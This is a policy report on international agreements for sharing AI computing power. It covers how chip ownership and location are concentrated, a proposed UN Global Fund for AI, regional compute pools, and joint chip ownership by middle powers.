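# International agreements on access to AI computing power: how to design them and when to negotiate

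## Who owns AI computing power and what an access agreement could promise

Computing power, or compute, is the processing capacity of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), together with the data centres and electricity those chips need. Five American companies own most of the world's supply. Most other countries rent much of what they use, and some governments have begun to ask how to secure enough of it for the long run. One answer is an access agreement between states, which promises some of them the use of compute they do not fully control.

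A government promised the use of computing power might receive a building full of chips in its own capital, a reserved share of a data centre on another continent, or a grant to spend on either. These promises differ greatly in how much they cost the giver and how easily the giver can withdraw them. The differences come from how the technology works and who holds it now.

### Chips, data centres and clouds

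An AI model is a long list of numbers, and a computer runs the model by multiplying and adding with them. Developers train a model by feeding it large quantities of text, images or other data and correcting the numbers a little at each step. For the largest models, this takes tens of thousands of chips or more running for weeks. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far less arithmetic per request, but it continues for as long as people use the model.

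AI chips, or accelerators, carry out a great many calculations at once. Ordinary processors could do the same calculations, but much too slowly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, gives the launch price of Nvidia's H100 in 2022 as $34,000. It puts the power draw of a single modern chip at about 1,000 watts, roughly that of a microwave oven running continuously. Chips of different makes and ages vary widely in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Epoch AI counts one of Google's seventh-generation TPU chips as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

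The chips run in data centres, which supply them with power, cooling and fast links to one another. One of the biggest is OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that it will cost $32 billion, cover an area larger than 450 football pitches and need enough electricity for the population of Seattle.

Few users of AI chips own any. Most rent time from a cloud provider, a company that lets many customers share its machines over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the market, with 67% of what businesses worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Together with Meta and Oracle, they make up the five "hyperscalers", the largest companies in the business. Providers group their data centres into cloud regions, each named after a nearby city. Lehdonvirta,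 Wú and Hawkins explain in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that customers must choose the region where their work will physically run, and that some regions offer older AI chips or none.

People in Kenya can use AI chips that are located in other countries. When a group at Oxford counted the large cloud providers' regions, South Africa was the only African country where any of them offered AI chips. A researcher in Nairobi who wants to train a translation model can therefore open an account, choose a region in South Africa or Ireland, upload her data and code, pay by the hour to use the chips there, and download the finished model.

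Using computing power in a distant country probably costs little extra. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank study of 85 countries, estimates that the cost of producing compute varies by only 12–20% between countries, because hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at a world price. Differences in regulation, finance and trust can easily outweigh that variation. A government that wants chips at home is therefore paying mostly for security and legal control, and only a little for cheaper compute.

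Rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also rent computing power, and own hardly any of the chips they use. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis owned by the rocket and AI company SpaceX, and part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year.

### Location, ownership and manufacture

Control over compute depends on where the chips are, which company owns or operates them, and which firms make them. A state has jurisdiction over its territory, so it can inspect a data centre there, tax it, set rules for its customers or, in extreme cases, seize it. The company running the machines decides who gets computing time and whose account to close, and it also answers to the government of its home country. The chipmakers decide who gets the next generation of chips, subject to export controls, which let a government block sales abroad or attach conditions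 to them.

Brazil has the first of these but not the other two. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes the Oxford census, which covers nine cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe. Brazil is the only South American country that hosts AI chips belonging to any of them, so its courts and regulators have jurisdiction over some of those chips. But none of the nine providers is Brazilian. Most of the chips in the census are Nvidia designs, and nearly all were made in Taiwan. If a provider withdrew after a dispute, Brazil might be able to keep the building and the machines, but it could not replace the machines without a foreign supplier's consent. Smaller Brazilian firms outside the census may own some chips, which would make Brazil slightly less dependent on foreign providers.

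*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public reports to examine who operates 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, worth a total of $360 billion. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by value, and 56% by value among projects whose reports mentioned AI. Operators from the host country accounted for 11% of the total value. These figures are rough because the search ended in 2024, the study used investment as a proxy for computing capacity, and it could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. Even so, they cast doubt on the common assumption that a data centre on national soil is a national asset.

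International law gives both the host state and the operator's home state a legal claim. Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own companies abroad, and both the United States and China have laws that oblige their firms to hand over data wherever they store it. Richardson and colleagues distinguish a legal claim from actual control, which depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and existing treaties. Liu and Turobov (2026) map the wider supply chain in *AI supply chain country report*. Swiss companies have a link to nine recorded positions in the chain, while Switzerland hosts one. Vietnamese companies have a link to one, while Vietnam hosts four, including a share of the world's chip assembly and testing. Like Richardson and colleagues, Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link establishes government control by itself.

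No country does all of the manufacturing. Nvidia designs the chips that make up about two thirds of the world's AI capacity, but the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all advanced AI chips, including those of Nvidia's main American rivals. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and the American firm Micron supply the specialised memory these chips use. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the lithography machines that print the chips' finest features. China has a separate, small supply chain centred on Huawei. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

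### What the published shares measure

The most complete figures on ownership come from Epoch AI, which estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world total and Meta about a tenth. The rest belonged to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, SpaceX, Chinese buyers, and many firms and laboratories with small holdings. The estimate is based on company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage of large purchases, and it counts chips sold, including some not yet installed. If installation takes three to six months, between 12 and 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation at that point.

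Governments own very little AI computing power. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest, and these projects made up about 15% of its AI sales in 2025. Yet most of the chips for these projects went to companies, as far as Epoch AI can tell. A state that promises computing power to another state is therefore usually promising something a private firm owns, so it needs either a contract with that firm or a law that binds the firm.

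Estimates of where AI computing power is located all put the United States first and China second, but they differ on the size of the gap. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts about 75% of the performance of known AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China. The data behind the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* come from the same line of research and run to July 2025. The shares calculated from them are 69% for the United States, 18% for China and 4% for the European Union. The newest estimate, from October 2026, uses customs records and domestic production to put 72% of all AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China.

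| What the count covers | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold, by owner, end of 2025 | 71% for the five hyperscalers alone | 6–7% without smuggled chips, about 10% with them | Epoch AI, Epoch AI |
| Chips since 2022, by destination | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Known AI supercomputers, 2025 | about 75% | 15% | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| Known AI clusters, July 2025 | 69% | 18% or more | Federal Reserve |
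| Cloud regions with AI chips | 20% | 17% | ITPro |

Estimates of China's share vary the most, partly because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world stock and about a third of China's total, which implies a Chinese share near 10% with the smuggled chips and 6 or 7% without them. At the top of the range, the share would be about 14%. Estimates also vary because lists of known clusters cover only a fraction of the world's capacity, an estimated 10–20% in the Federal Reserve data, and a few large sites can change the result substantially. Ownership figures also leave out the compute that Chinese firms rent from data centres abroad, so China may use more compute than it owns.

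The census in the last row of the table found AI chips in 132 cloud regions across 33 countries, including 26 regions in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. These counts can hide large differences in computing power, because a region counts once whether it holds a few hundred chips or a hundred thousand. Chip quality also varies. When Lehdonvirta and colleagues took an earlier census in October 2023, China had more regions with AI chips than the United States, 27 against 22, but none offered the H100, then the best chip available. Eight American regions and one Dutch region did. The later census is still useful for showing which countries host any AI chips at all. In nine of the 33 countries, the hardware was suitable only for running models, and well over a hundred other countries had no cloud regions with AI chips.

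The October 2026 location figure and the ownership figure are probably the best guides for an agreement. They measure different things, and both are just above 70% only by coincidence. American companies also own chips in Ireland, Japan and the Gulf, and some of the chips in the United States belong to others.

All of these shares are of a total that is growing very fast. Epoch AI finds that the capacity chip makers add each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The world's stock about tripled in 2025. If a treaty had guaranteed a country 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, that would have been 0.5% of the world total. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, the same chips would make up 0.2% after one year and 0.08% after two.

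### How compute differs from oil and land

Governments have long experience of sharing out scarce resources. Compute differs from oil, the resource officials and researchers often compare it with, in ways that affect which treaty terms would be useful.

Unlike land or oil in the ground, computing power goes out of date. In Epoch AI's analysis of leading chips, the median time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model (one of the largest and most capable of its time) trained on it was 3.9 years, with individual designs ranging from 2.3 to 4.5 years. Older chips stay in wide use for longer, but for lighter work. A country that receives newly released chips in 2027 can expect them to drop out of frontier training around 2031, and a twenty-year agreement would have to provide for replacing the hardware several times.

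Computing power also cannot be stored. An oil importer can fill its tanks in a good year and draw on them in a bad one, but the hours a chip sits idle are lost. The closest equivalent is to own spare chips, which cost money, take up power connections and age while unused. A country can save what computing power has produced, such as a trained model, but it still needs working chips to run that model.

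The third difference is that a cloud provider can cut off access to rented computing power at any time, even from another continent, leaving the customer with only the files it has copied elsewhere. An oil seller cannot take back a shipment once the tanker has unloaded.

### Four kinds of promise

Chips on the country's own soil are the most tangible thing an agreement could offer. The host gains territorial jurisdiction over them and, in a crisis, physical possession. What else it gains depends on the clauses about ownership and operation. If the agreement requires only that the chips be "located in" the country, the host would be in the same position as Brazil. The host also has to secure the electricity. The treaty would need to specify the type of chip and who pays for newer chips to replace them, or the recipient may end up with hardware that can run models built elsewhere but is unsuitable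 for training the country's own models.

A country without spare power or a large budget might do better with a share of capacity elsewhere, such as a tenth of a data centre in a partner state, which its own researchers could use from home. Lokshin's cost estimates suggest that it would lose little on price. If the agreement promises a percentage of a growing pool rather than a fixed number of chips, the country's access keeps pace with the technology. The agreement would also have to define what the percentage measures. The H100-equivalent is based on peak speed, which ignores memory and the links between chips. Both matter for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In one recent year the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to figures on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. A partner could therefore meet a target based on peak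 speed by handing over its oldest machines. Compliance would also be difficult to check, because cloud companies treat the number of chips in each region as highly confidential. None of the ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed, three of them from the large providers, would or could give a figure.

Continuity of service is a more modest promise, and it adds no capacity. The country keeps buying compute, or access to finished models, and the other side promises not to cut it off. This places almost no burden on the giver until there is a shortage or a dispute, which is when the recipient wants to rely on it. Much would depend on how the agreement defines continuity, because a provider can keep an account open and still raise the price, lengthen the queue or hold back its newest chips. A treaty that forbids only disconnection would permit all of that. The agreement would have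 to bind both the company and its home government, since either can stop the service.

Money to buy compute is the easiest promise to write down and to divide among many countries, and it lets each recipient choose between renting and building. But it secures no chips. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes chip production as the binding limit on new capacity in 2026, with additional factories years away. While that lasts, a subsidy to one group of buyers mostly moves chips away from another group or pushes up the price. The hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, so a fixed grant bought nearly a quarter less compute in May than at the start of the year. Over longer periods, however, the computation that a dollar of new hardware provides has doubled roughly every two and a half years.

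## A common fund or pool open to all countries

Some proposals would give every country at least a little computing power, regardless of what it can afford or which great power it sides with. The best known is a Global Fund for AI. António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, set a target of $3 billion for it at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, according to UN News (2026). Other proposals would have states share chips in regional centres, pass on capacity that companies donate, or buy computing time jointly, as poorer countries already do with vaccines.

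### Why supporters want access for everyone

The South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, says in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that AI is above all a development issue for the global South. It warns that most developing countries risk becoming dependent on foreign systems, some of them trained on those countries' own national data. Private investors are unlikely to prevent this in the poorest countries because expected returns there are too low for the risk, a point Guterres made to the General Assembly in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). Early disadvantages also compound, because researchers leave for countries that have chips, and investors then see even less reason to build in the countries losing researchers.

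Supporters also appeal to self-determination. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines this as a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own people's values and needs, without undue outside control. A health ministry that rents a foreign chatbot for its clinics has to wait for the supplier to improve it in the local language. With some compute, a few engineers and an openly published model, the ministry could make the improvements itself. States that control AI resources could also use them to extract concessions, as states that control oil or financial networks do now. In a 2024 brief to the G20, T20 Brasil, a network of think tanks, therefore asks governments to rule out remote control over computing hardware.

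Universal access would spare countries from choosing a patron. Leading AI states have most reason to help partners that can offer something in return, such as minerals, ports or cheap electricity, and the poorest states often have little to offer. Some supporters also argue for acting early. Wendy Hall, a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, hoped that a fund would keep Western countries from repeating their mistakes on climate change, according to *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech* (2024).

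These arguments support a minimum for every country better than they support equal shares. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% were online in 2023. A country with few people online can make good use of a small amount of compute, but would probably gain more from power lines and engineers than from a large cluster. The South Centre itself says that access without the capability to use it "does not amount to inclusion".

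### What countries could share

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three ways to share the benefits of AI. Governments and companies could share the resources that go into AI, such as chips, data and technical training. They could share access to finished systems, through open models, subsidies or lower prices in poor countries. Or they could share the financial proceeds, through taxes and foreign aid, public ownership of company shares, or an arrangement like the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would commit in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold.

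Access to a finished AI system is probably the most useful form of support for most people. A ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month in January 2025, at least a fifth of average monthly income in low-income countries, so a discount could reach millions of people who will never train a model. The supplier would still decide what the system does and which languages it handles well. Giving money leaves recipients the most choice, since they can also spend it on something other than AI.

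Shared compute mainly helps local developers, who can use it to train models, adapt existing ones or run services for others. Dennis and colleagues point out that chips do little for a country without data or skilled staff, and vice versa. Cloud time is practical for donors because they can adjust it for each user without shipping hardware.

### Who would pay, decide and qualify

Under the Secretary-General's 2025 plan, the Global Fund would start with $1–3 billion in voluntary contributions from governments and foundations. Large technology platforms might add 0.01–0.05% of the value of their transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $1 billion a year would take $2 trillion in annual transactions. The plan cites Unitaid, a health agency that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 through a charge on airline tickets. But passengers have to pay that charge, while a platform could stop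 donating after a bad year.

A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would run the Fund, and independent technical panels would assess its investments. The plan sorts countries into five tiers, from tier 0, where electricity and connectivity are unreliable and few officials know the technology, to tier 4, where companies train their own large models. The Fund would concentrate on tier 0 and parts of tier 1. Most of these countries are among the 92 that the UN classes as least developed, landlocked developing or small island developing states. They would submit a budget and goals when applying for grants, and the Fund might hold back later payments until they met agreed milestones. The plan has no formula for dividing computing time. It treats compute as one part of a minimum capacity that also includes skills, data, models and a national strategy.

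Guterres also suggests copying the bonds that finance Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for lower-income countries. Donors make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges, and Gavi can spend the money at once. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. This kind of financing would suit buildings and power connections better than chips, since donors could still be paying for chips a decade after those chips were last used for frontier training.

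In a regional compute bank, several states or a development bank would pay for a shared cluster, and researchers could apply for time on it. Dennis and colleagues compare such a pool to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They suggest that its members and intended users agree on the criteria for allocating time, which might include where an applicant works and whether the project would benefit poorer countries. A civil society statement published in 2026 by CADE, a project supporting civil society in digital policy, also calls for a "CERN for AI", with a central hub and a network of research centres. The comparison is more helpful on financing than on allocation. CERN's members share machines that none of them would build alone, but they use them for a limited set of experiments. The board of a compute bank would have to rank a stream of unrelated requests, from crop forecasts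 to speech recognition.

A fund that uses donated capacity does not need a large budget. In the Secretary-General's plan, companies would offer compute credits, which pay for cloud services, and a UN-supported office would match them with countries that asked for help. Companies might also sell computing power at cost in return for contact with new markets and talent. The donor pays and decides how much to give, and the recipient uses the capacity according to its national AI strategy. Donations are hard to value because a credit for idle older chips costs a cloud company far less than its list price suggests. T20 South Africa's *Unlocking AI Capacity in Low-and Middle-Income Countries (LMICs)* therefore proposes that the G20 agree on how to value donated compute, data and expert time.

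The Brazilian institute ITS Rio has proposed a "Gavi for AI". Its director, Fabro Steibel, described the plan at an Internet Governance Forum session in June 2025, recorded in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025). Countries and foundations would pool their money. One group would raise and account for it, another would set the technical specification, and a third would decide how to distribute what the alliance bought. Membership could extend well beyond the poorest states, since Steibel's example was Brazil, which has about 1% of the world's data centres and 0.2% of its computing power. The parts of the plan that Steibel presented did not include a formula for the third group to follow.

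The argument for joint purchasing is that it gives buyers more bargaining power. In the late 1990s many countries bought vaccines separately from a handful of manufacturers, and ITS Rio's *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power* attributes their poor results to weak negotiating positions, short supply and inexperienced buyers. Conditions in today's chip market are similar, but a large guaranteed order is worth most to a manufacturer with spare capacity or uncertain demand, and AI chipmakers currently have neither. Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI said at the same session that unequal access was only part of the problem, because everyone needed more compute. An alliance of poorer buyers would compete with large cloud companies for the same chips, much as COVAX, the pool for Covid-19 vaccines, competed with rich governments.

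### What the UN process has produced

The UN has been considering a fund since September 2024, when the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI recommended one. Capacity Media's *UN experts propose global AI framework to foster equitable development* reported that the body also proposed a network to supply researchers with training, data and computing resources. That month member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital policy that did not create the fund. According to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, they asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options", and he delivered them in July 2025.

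A year later, delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills. The co-chairs' summary does not bind governments, and the participants had different priorities. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) says that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent working-level officials, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

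The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reported that later that month, in Shanghai, Guterres promised to present recommendations on the fund soon. On 23 November 2026, a UN report carried by allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, still described the fund as something he "has proposed". He leaves office at the end of December. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, and its current mandate provides for no later session.

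The capacity network has moved faster. Fourteen countries, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, had nominated institutions by February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. By July, more than twenty had. But nominating an existing institution requires little from a government and does not oblige it to share any chips.

### India's and China's offers

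India has presented its programme as a model for other developing countries. The programme aims to provide more than 38,000 AI chips as public infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026), an account of a session at the February summit. Saurabh Garg, one of the speakers, proposed a platform called Maitri through which countries could share AI resources. The platform is still only a proposal, and India's chips serve Indian users first.

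China is building a separate organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, and China's planning agency released an action plan that includes computing among eight areas of cooperation. Tanner and colleagues describe the organisation, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai, as part of an alternative structure for governing AI. A country that joined to avoid dependence on American firms might therefore come to depend on Chinese ones. China's capacity to help is also limited, because Huawei produces only a small fraction of the AI compute that Nvidia does.

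### Money promised and money spent

Most of the sums in this debate are targets or pledges, and many cover training and other kinds of assistance as well as compute.

| Initiative | Sum | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | $3 billion | Target, 2026 | UN News |
| Africa AI fund | $60 billion | Announced, 2025 | United Nations |
| US Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI | $100 million | Pledged, 2024 | Dennis and colleagues |
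| AI for development in Africa (Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners) | $100 million | Committed, 2023 | Dennis and colleagues |
| Canadian and British "equal compute network" | $10 million | Committed, 2025 | Digital Watch |
| US Export-Import Bank financing for purchases of American AI | Nearly $8 million | Authorised, 2020–2023 | Dennis and colleagues |

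None of these figures measures computing time delivered. Guterres warned in 2025 that several recent announcements had no identified source of funding. By contrast, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, one of his models, has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. The UN also has a small Digital Cooperation Fund, but compute is not among its priorities for 2026, which are the scientific panel and the Dialogue, public digital services, coordination and open-source software.

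### What $3 billion would buy

If the Global Fund reached its target and spent everything on cloud computing, it could buy a billion hours of H100 time at $3 an hour. That price is a round assumption, since rental prices vary with the provider and the length of the contract. The purchased hours would keep about 28,500 H100s running day and night for four years, the longest period in the Secretary-General's plan. This is about 0.14% of the computing capacity that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025, and fewer chips than India alone intends to provide, though not all of India's are H100s.

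An equal division among the 92 vulnerable states would give each one $32.6 million, enough for about 310 chips for the four years. It would be enough for 465 chips at $2 an hour, or 233 at $4. But the Fund also has to pay for skills, data and everything else in the plan, and if a third of its money went to compute, each country would have about 100 chips. With that many, a university could adapt open models to local languages or a ministry could run a modest public service, but neither could train a leading model. The compute for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost an estimated $78 million, more than twice a country's share of the Fund.

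Equal division among countries would give Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, as many chips as Ethiopia, with more than 100 million. Division by population would leave Tuvalu with almost nothing. Dennis and colleagues list this choice as an unsettled question. A regional pool could avoid part of the problem by letting a country use many chips for a month and none for the rest of the year.

### Whether governments would pay

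Dennis and colleagues take seriously the objection that sharing is politically unworkable. Sharing requires governments to send money abroad, or companies to give up revenue, and no court can make them keep an international promise. The record of foreign aid supports the objection. Rich countries have long had a UN target of giving 0.7% of national income, but in 2023 only five of 31 exceeded it, so poorer governments would have good reason to doubt a new pledge.

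The report's main reply is that donors can start with cheap, low-risk measures, such as internet infrastructure and AI applications for health or farming, while negotiating the harder questions. It also argues that sharing can benefit the donor by opening markets for its companies and winning support for its foreign policy. These benefits give a leading AI state a plausible reason to pay for access abroad, but a weaker reason to pay into a common fund, where it would have little say over who benefited and would get little of the credit. A government acting from self-interest would probably prefer to help chosen partners directly.

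Slow progress in the two years since the advisory body's recommendation also supports the sceptics, at least on speed. Still, $3 billion is only about a tenth of what a single data centre such as Stargate Abilene costs. A coalition of medium-sized donors could finance the Fund without the United States or China, especially if it used binding multi-year pledges like those behind Gavi's bonds. The coalition would still have to buy its compute from American or Chinese companies, or from others using their chips. Redirecting a large part of the world's chips to poorer countries would be much harder, because the companies and governments that hold them would have to give up something they value.

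### Whether sharing would spread dangerous capabilities

Distributing compute more widely could help more people misuse AI, for instance by attacking computer networks or developing biological weapons. It could also bring new developers into the race at the frontier, and competitors under pressure may cut back on safety testing. Dennis and colleagues accept that these harms could outweigh the benefits of some schemes. The harms would cross borders, and poorer countries would have the fewest resources to deal with them.

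They suggest several safeguards. Cloud providers could classify what customers are running and look for signs of a large training run. Developers could offer their systems only through an interface they monitor, which would let them enforce rules on use. Future chips might have controls built in, though that needs much more research.

The risk a scheme adds depends heavily on how it divides the compute. A hundred chips per country would be too few to create a new frontier developer. They would be enough to strip the safeguards from an open model, but anyone who wants to do this can already rent the few chips needed from a commercial provider. A fund that spreads its money thinly therefore seems to add little danger. A single pool could add more, because it might be able to pay for training at the largest scale. Dennis and colleagues cite a forecast that the largest training runs could cost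 $1 billion by 2027, so a $3 billion facility could afford one or two. Its members would need to agree on security, which projects to allow and what to do with a dangerous model before the facility started running.

Such controls conflict with one of the main reasons for sharing compute. A provider that can see what a laboratory in Dakar is running, and stop it, has the kind of power over Senegal's AI that supporters of self-determination want to remove. The T20 Brasil brief would prohibit remote control of the hardware altogether. As a compromise, the pool's own members could inspect large training runs and leave small jobs private, with a threshold that every user knew in advance. Members would have to revise the threshold often, because the compute needed to build a given capability keeps falling.

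## Shared ownership among middle powers

A fund that rents computing power leaves its members dependent on the companies that own the chips. Some researchers therefore propose that middle powers buy and run chips together. Middle powers are states that have useful money, industry, energy or talent but cannot match the United States or China on their own. The proposals range from a joint laboratory that would train its own frontier models to a modest reserve for emergencies. European states already share supercomputers, and the European Union (EU) is now choosing companies to build much larger sites.

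### Why own chips, and why share them

The case for ownership is that a supplier can cut off its customers. According to *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026), the US Department of Commerce gave Anthropic ninety minutes' notice on 13 June 2026 to restrict its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to American citizens. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide rather than build the necessary controls in that time. The EU's extensive AI laws could not keep the models available to Europeans.

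A country with its own chips could at least have kept running other models. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* also argues that foreign companies and governments would hesitate to cut off a continent that owned a meaningful share of the world's compute. It puts Europe's current share at about 5%, so any deterrent is probably still weak. A stake in a plant abroad gives less protection than a plant at home. Iran held a stake in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company in France, and received no fuel from it.

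According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), states that adopt American or Chinese AI systems become dependent on them and risk data theft, worse terms of trade and loss of service. But states that avoid these systems may fall behind rivals that use AI to speed up research, industry and military operations.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, offer a partial alternative. Abecassis and colleagues counter that some licences prohibit military uses, and that governments may block the release of open models once these become dangerous enough. Their estimates of how far open models trail the best closed ones range from three months to more than six. That lag would matter little to a tax office or a school system, but it matters more in cyber defence, where an attacker may have the newer model.

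States have to pool their money because of how AI costs are structured. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI website, compares training a model to writing a book, and running the model to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so ten countries can split the cost. Each country can then pay to run the model on its own machines, according to how much its people use it.

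### The Oxford blueprint

Abecassis and 28 co-authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wrote the most detailed plan for joint training, a blueprint that Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025. They propose a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries that have skilled researchers, data and chips but cannot stay at the frontier alone. They define members by these capabilities and leave the list of countries open. When they consider existing compute, they look at the G7 countries other than the United States: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan.

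The partnership would train general models that are strong in reasoning, planning and handling images as well as text, with an emphasis on reliability. Companies and governments in member states would adapt these models to particular uses. Members would keep buying American chips rather than try to replace the whole supply chain at once.

In October 2025, the six countries had 79,000 H100-equivalents in known clusters, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The blueprint adds planned European machines to the six countries' total, mainly five "gigafactories", very large AI data centres with EU support that are each planned to have at least 100,000 chips by 2027. Its cost projections assume that past trends continue, with training costs growing 2.4-fold a year and hardware costs 1.9-fold.

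| Projected cost | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading compute cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

These prices are for one run and one cluster, and a leading laboratory may pay for several in a year. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the figures are uncertain and cite higher forecasts, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a training run would cost $5–10 billion by 2026.

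Construction has already exceeded the projections for clusters. Stargate Abilene will cost an estimated $32 billion, well above the blueprint's figure for 2028, though a whole site includes more than its computing hardware. SpaceX plans a 6-gigawatt campus in Arizona (Sean, 2026, *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses that face votes*), but it still needs a county permit and a power contract. If built, the campus would have 40 times the power that the EU requires of a large gigafactory.

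The pool also looks small when measured in chips. If each planned chip is counted as one H100, the existing clusters and the five gigafactories would together hold about 580,000 H100-equivalents. That is 3% of what chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's stock. Newer chips count for two or more H100s each, so the pool could be twice as large, but it would still have much less compute than any of the leading American companies.

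Abecassis and colleagues answer that the partnership need not match American spending. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France built models nearly as good as the leading ones with less money, and a public project could try new methods that companies neglect. This is a fair argument for staying near the frontier but a weaker one for reaching it, because a rival with ten times the chips can adopt an efficient method as soon as it learns of it.

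The blueprint also gives an optimistic picture of the available talent. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who emigrated to work for American companies. A partnership might try to recruit them, but it would have to match their salaries.

Most of the staff and chips would be in a few core facilities, so not every member would host one. Members could contribute money, hardware, data or people, and would receive licences and access in proportion to their contributions. Appointed managers would run the project under the oversight of member governments, without waiting for consensus on each decision. The founders would decide whether to license the models or release them openly. Abecassis and colleagues draw on the records of CERN, Airbus, the fusion project ITER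 and the satellite consortium Intelsat, but give no voting rule and no formula for comparing the value of contributed data and chips. Governments would probably spend much of the negotiation on those two points.

### A smaller pool as a spare wheel

García-Herrero and Dutta think middle powers can protect themselves with far less. They argue that only two states can build the whole chain of AI production, and that the rest should stop trying. Their alternative, "programmable sovereignty", combines rules on how AI systems behave with just enough hardware, above all pooled compute, to make those rules credible. Members would keep buying foreign chips and models in normal times. If a supplier cut them off, they would move their most important services to the pool and negotiate while it kept those services running.

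García-Herrero and Dutta compare the pool to a spare wheel, which gets a driver to the next exit. They accept the objection that dependent states remain dependent when they join together, and claim only that the pool would make their dependence reversible. That aim is more modest than the blueprint's and more achievable. Even if the United States stopped selling chips, those already in the pool would keep working for years.

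A backup pool of chips also needs models to run. Anthropic's withdrawal took away the models themselves, so members would have to keep tested open models ready. Chips lose value while they sit idle, so the sensible course is to use the pool for ordinary research and give essential services the right to displace that work in an emergency. An agreement would have to list those services in advance and specify whose hospitals come first if two members lose access in the same week.

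García-Herrero and Dutta do not say how many chips the pool needs, but they recommend that members track the share of critical public work that has no alternative within the coalition. That share would be a reasonable basis for deciding the pool's size.

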